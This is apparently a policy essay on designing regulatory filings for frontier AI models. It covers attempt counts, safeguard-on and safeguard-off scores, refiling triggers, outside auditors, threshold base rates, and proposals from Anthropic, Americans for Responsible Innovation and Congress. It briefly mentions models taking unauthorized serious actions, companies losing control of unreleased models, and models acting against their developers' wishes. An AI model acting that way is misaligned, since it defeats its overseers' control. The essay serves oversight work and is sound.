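Raw results matter because a summary score depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose that a model breaks into a test network in 10% of attempts. A company that gives it one attempt will report a success rate of about 10%. A company that gives it ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65%:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

With fifty attempts, the figure is over 99%. All three companies could be describing the same model, but an official could not tell without knowing the number of attempts.

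A filing should report the model's scores both with and without safeguards. A model that solves 2% of a set of dangerous virology problems with its safeguards on looks harmless, but if it solves 70% with them off, nearly all of the protection comes from the safeguards. The official should then ask how long the safeguards would hold up against a determined attacker and how well the company guards the weights. For a model with public weights, only the 70% matters, since anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards.

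To prevent predicate creep, the company would compare each new model with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor. Someone has to keep that older model working. The test will also eventually become too easy, and the company could then run the old and new tests on the same few models so that officials can still relate old scores to new ones.

New tests can also reveal abilities that a model already had when it was released. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more control over its written reasoning than any model available in October 2026. The benchmark for that ability did not exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew about it and even a perfect filing could not have included it.

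### Use inside the company and later changes

A filing duty that begins only at release does not cover a company's internal use of its models, which can include building the next one. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities. It warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do. If companies began producing a new generation every two months, a report updated every six months could miss two generations.

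Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon concludes that AI was not significantly speeding up AI research from end to end, although models had begun to automate some parts of it. A regulator would learn more from filings that reported the same few figures every quarter, such as the share of code changes that take effect without a person reading them, or the share of experiments that models design themselves.

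Between regular filings, certain events should require a new one:

- a score crosses a declared threshold, even in a private test
- further training raises a dangerous-capability score by a set amount, however little computation it used
- the model gets new tools, such as open internet access
- the company publishes the weights
- the model does something serious that nobody authorized, whether or not it causes harm
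- a new test reveals an ability that the last filing did not mention

Under the first rule, the company whose model broke into a bank in the earlier example would have to report the break-in if it had declared a threshold for that kind of attack. The second rule depends on the company rerunning its tests after each update, which is fairly easy when the tests are automated. Tests that need human specialists would have to be run less often.

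### Signatures and outside testers

Somebody at the company should sign the filing and face penalties if it is false. Most fields should require a number, a date or a file, to discourage vague answers.

But an honest officer can still sign off on a poor test. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside firms that the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong, given AISI's work, but the concern about outside firms is fair, because a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason not to test a model too hard.

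Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that government examiners do all the checking at first. If enough qualified private firms emerged, two of them would eventually check each developer for every type of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. If the two firms disagreed sharply about the same model, officials would know that at least one had missed something or made a mistake.

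On September 12, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to using independent evaluators, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Four days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups welcomed such promises in a letter to Senate leaders but said audits should be compulsory. They also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

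Until audits are compulsory, a field on outside testing would at least show how much access the company gave testers. Without that field, "independent experts tested the model" could mean they had two days with the public chatbot or six weeks with the safety filters off.

### Twenty filings or a thousand

Even a good form becomes less useful if too many companies have to complete it. To illustrate, suppose that a regulator receives 988 filings, China's total in mid-2026, and that four of the models are dangerous. Suppose also that each filing includes a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

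In a second case, the law uses a threshold to select 20 frontier models before anyone files, including all four dangerous ones. In a third case, one of the four falls below the threshold.

| | All 988 models | 20 models, including all four dangerous ones | 20 models, including three dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Safe models flagged | 49.2 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
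| Total flagged | about 52 | 4 | about 3 |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 6% | 80% | 74% |
| Dangerous models missed, out of four | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

With 988 filings, the regulator would have to investigate about 52 models to find three dangerous ones. If each investigation took 20 working days, one team would need more than 1,000 working days, compared with 80 if only four models were flagged. With 15 wrong flags for every correct one, officials might also stop taking the flags seriously.

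A second, independent test with the same error rates would cut the 52 models to about five, roughly half of them dangerous. But the two tests together would catch only 64% of the dangerous models, because each misses a fifth of those it is run on.

Limited budgets are another reason to be selective. AISI's annual budget of roughly $80 million would come to about $4 million per filing if there were 20 filings, or $81,000 if there were 988. The $10 million budget of its American counterpart would come to $500,000 per filing for 20 filings, or about $10,000 for 988.

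### What a threshold misses

In the third case in the table, the threshold causes the regulator to miss twice as many dangerous models, and no filing would reveal this. The system appears to work well because most of its flags are still correct.

Capable models, if not clearly dangerous ones, have already fallen below computation thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly used too little computation to be covered by California's vetoed 2024 bill. A few months later, the small o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model", although the company promoted it as more capable than its earlier GPT-4o, according to Fortune.

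Random checks below the threshold would rarely help. If one of the other 968 models is dangerous and the regulator tests 50 of them at random, it has only about a 4% chance of catching it:

(50 ÷ 968) × 0.8 ≈ 0.04

Regulators could narrow their search by looking at which models a new model was built from. The law could require a full filing for any model, whatever its size, that a company had trained from a frontier model or on its output. Everyone else could submit a short form with contact details and a list of parent models. These rules would still miss a criminal who modifies public weights at home, so the original developer would have to test how dangerous its model could become after such changes.

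The law could also use test scores to decide who has to file. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would combine them with computing power, computing cost, revenue and research spending. Americans for Responsible Innovation would start with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year in training costs, then switch to a definition based on capabilities once one is workable.

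Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a company would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring the company under the law. This objection is strong against using biology or hacking tests for this purpose, but much weaker against general tests of coding and mathematics, because companies want high scores on those and advertise them.

### Regulating companies instead of models

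Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that pass a threshold, such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. They compare AI developers to banks. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but a bank can make a safe product risky overnight by changing how it operates. An AI company can do the same by giving a model new tools or dismissing the staff who monitor it.

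Some dangers would not appear in any model's filing. A foreign government might steal a method for training powerful models, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company could also quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such things. Spending is easier for officials to measure than capability and changes more slowly.

This is a good way to decide who has to file, and probably better than using computation alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what a filing must contain. They accept that some requirements could concern individual models, so a law could use their trigger and still require the ten fields. If the law required information only about the company, officials might know that the company's security was excellent but not that its latest model could design a pathogen.

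A spending trigger also leaves out small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this as an advantage because it protects start-ups and lets officials concentrate on the few companies at the frontier. But a small company could fine-tune someone else's open model for hacking while spending far less than $1 billion.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's proposal would require companies to publish a safety framework and name an officer responsible for it. They would also publish a system card for each new model and whenever they add a substantial new capability to an existing one. The card would summarize the tests, the results and the precautions. Deliberately false or materially misleading statements about compliance would be illegal.

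The rule about new capabilities is better than one based on computation because it would catch a short round of training that greatly improved a model. The proposal is also short and clear enough for a legislature to adopt quickly. But it calls for summaries instead of raw results, and it does not give outsiders access to the model. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and models that act against the wishes of their developers and users, so it leaves out a model that follows a criminal's instructions to help break into a hospital's network.

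Companies would have 30 days to correct a violation. That is reasonable for a missing web page but too long when weights are about to become public, since users spread Meta's first LLaMA model across the internet within a week.

### Disclosing how AI builds AI

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). The aim is to give the federal government a closer look at this work, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

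Under the group's August blueprint, companies would file confidential quarterly reports with figures that an auditor can check and an account of how people oversee the automated research. They would report any material change within four business days. The government would publish only combined totals, once a year.

These reports would give officials early warning that AI development was speeding up. If models went from doing a tenth of a company's research to half of it in one quarter, officials would know to expect the next model sooner and to prepare tests for it. But the reports would not show what that model could do, because a company could automate most of its research and still produce a harmless model, or produce a dangerous one through ordinary human work. The reports would therefore be most useful alongside test results, and the blueprint also includes safety standards and government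 examinations.

### Proposals in Congress

Several federal proposals in 2026 would also have required disclosure. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure for certain AI companies. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, which could suspend much of what New York and California now require.

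In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, a supporter of another disclosure bill says that openness encourages companies to compete on safety. That is plausible for privacy, which customers care about, but less so for dangerous capabilities. Few customers choose a chatbot because it lacks information about pathogens, and a high score on a hacking test may attract security companies.

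Senate negotiators were also working on a stricter approach that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care gives a company a reason to test for dangers that no form mentions, because it could be liable for carelessness if it didn't. It could also make the company reluctant to record what it finds, because the record might be used against it in court, though a compulsory filing would limit that reluctance.

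### Secrecy and hazardous information

Companies will object that a detailed filing would reveal trade secrets, and a competitor could learn a good deal from an exact account of how a model was trained. Keeping filings confidential removes most of this risk, although officials sometimes leave for jobs in the industry and could take what they know with them. Regulators should also not ask for details unrelated to safety.

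Raw results on biological weapons pose a more serious problem, because a successful answer may be a set of instructions. An office that stored such answers from every frontier developer would be an attractive target for spies. Each developer could instead keep the most dangerous files on its own premises, let cleared officials read them there, and submit only their digital fingerprints. If the developer later altered or replaced a file, its fingerprint would no longer match the one submitted.

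Too much government secrecy can also make filings less useful. By mid-October 2026, the Trump administration had not published its framework for testing frontier models. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, or whether companies could still share models with other governments. A developer needs to see the government's threshold to declare a test that matches it. Some details of a hacking test should stay secret so that developers can't train their models to pass it, but the government could publish the types of risk and the consequences of a bad result.

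### Cost and skill

The cost of these requirements would depend mostly on how many companies had to file. If a full filing cost $2 million, for example, it would take up 2% of the annual training budget of a company at the $100 million threshold, but it would ruin many start-ups. For the largest developers, a month's delay would probably matter more than the money, especially if a competitor were about to release a similar model. Officials could reduce the delay by reviewing the planned tests while the company is still training the model.

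The shortage of skilled officials is harder to solve. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the government's lack of technical expertise as a reason to keep the rules simple and cover few companies. Thousands of raw test records would be of little use to an office where nobody could interpret them, and a long filing might even leave officials worse off if it made them think they knew more than they did.

Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests hiring examiners through a national laboratory, which can offer higher pay than most of the civil service. Some would work as a permanent team that follows each developer closely, as Federal Reserve supervisors do with the largest banks. An examiner who had followed one company for years would know how its testers usually worked and be more likely to notice if they suddenly tried less hard.
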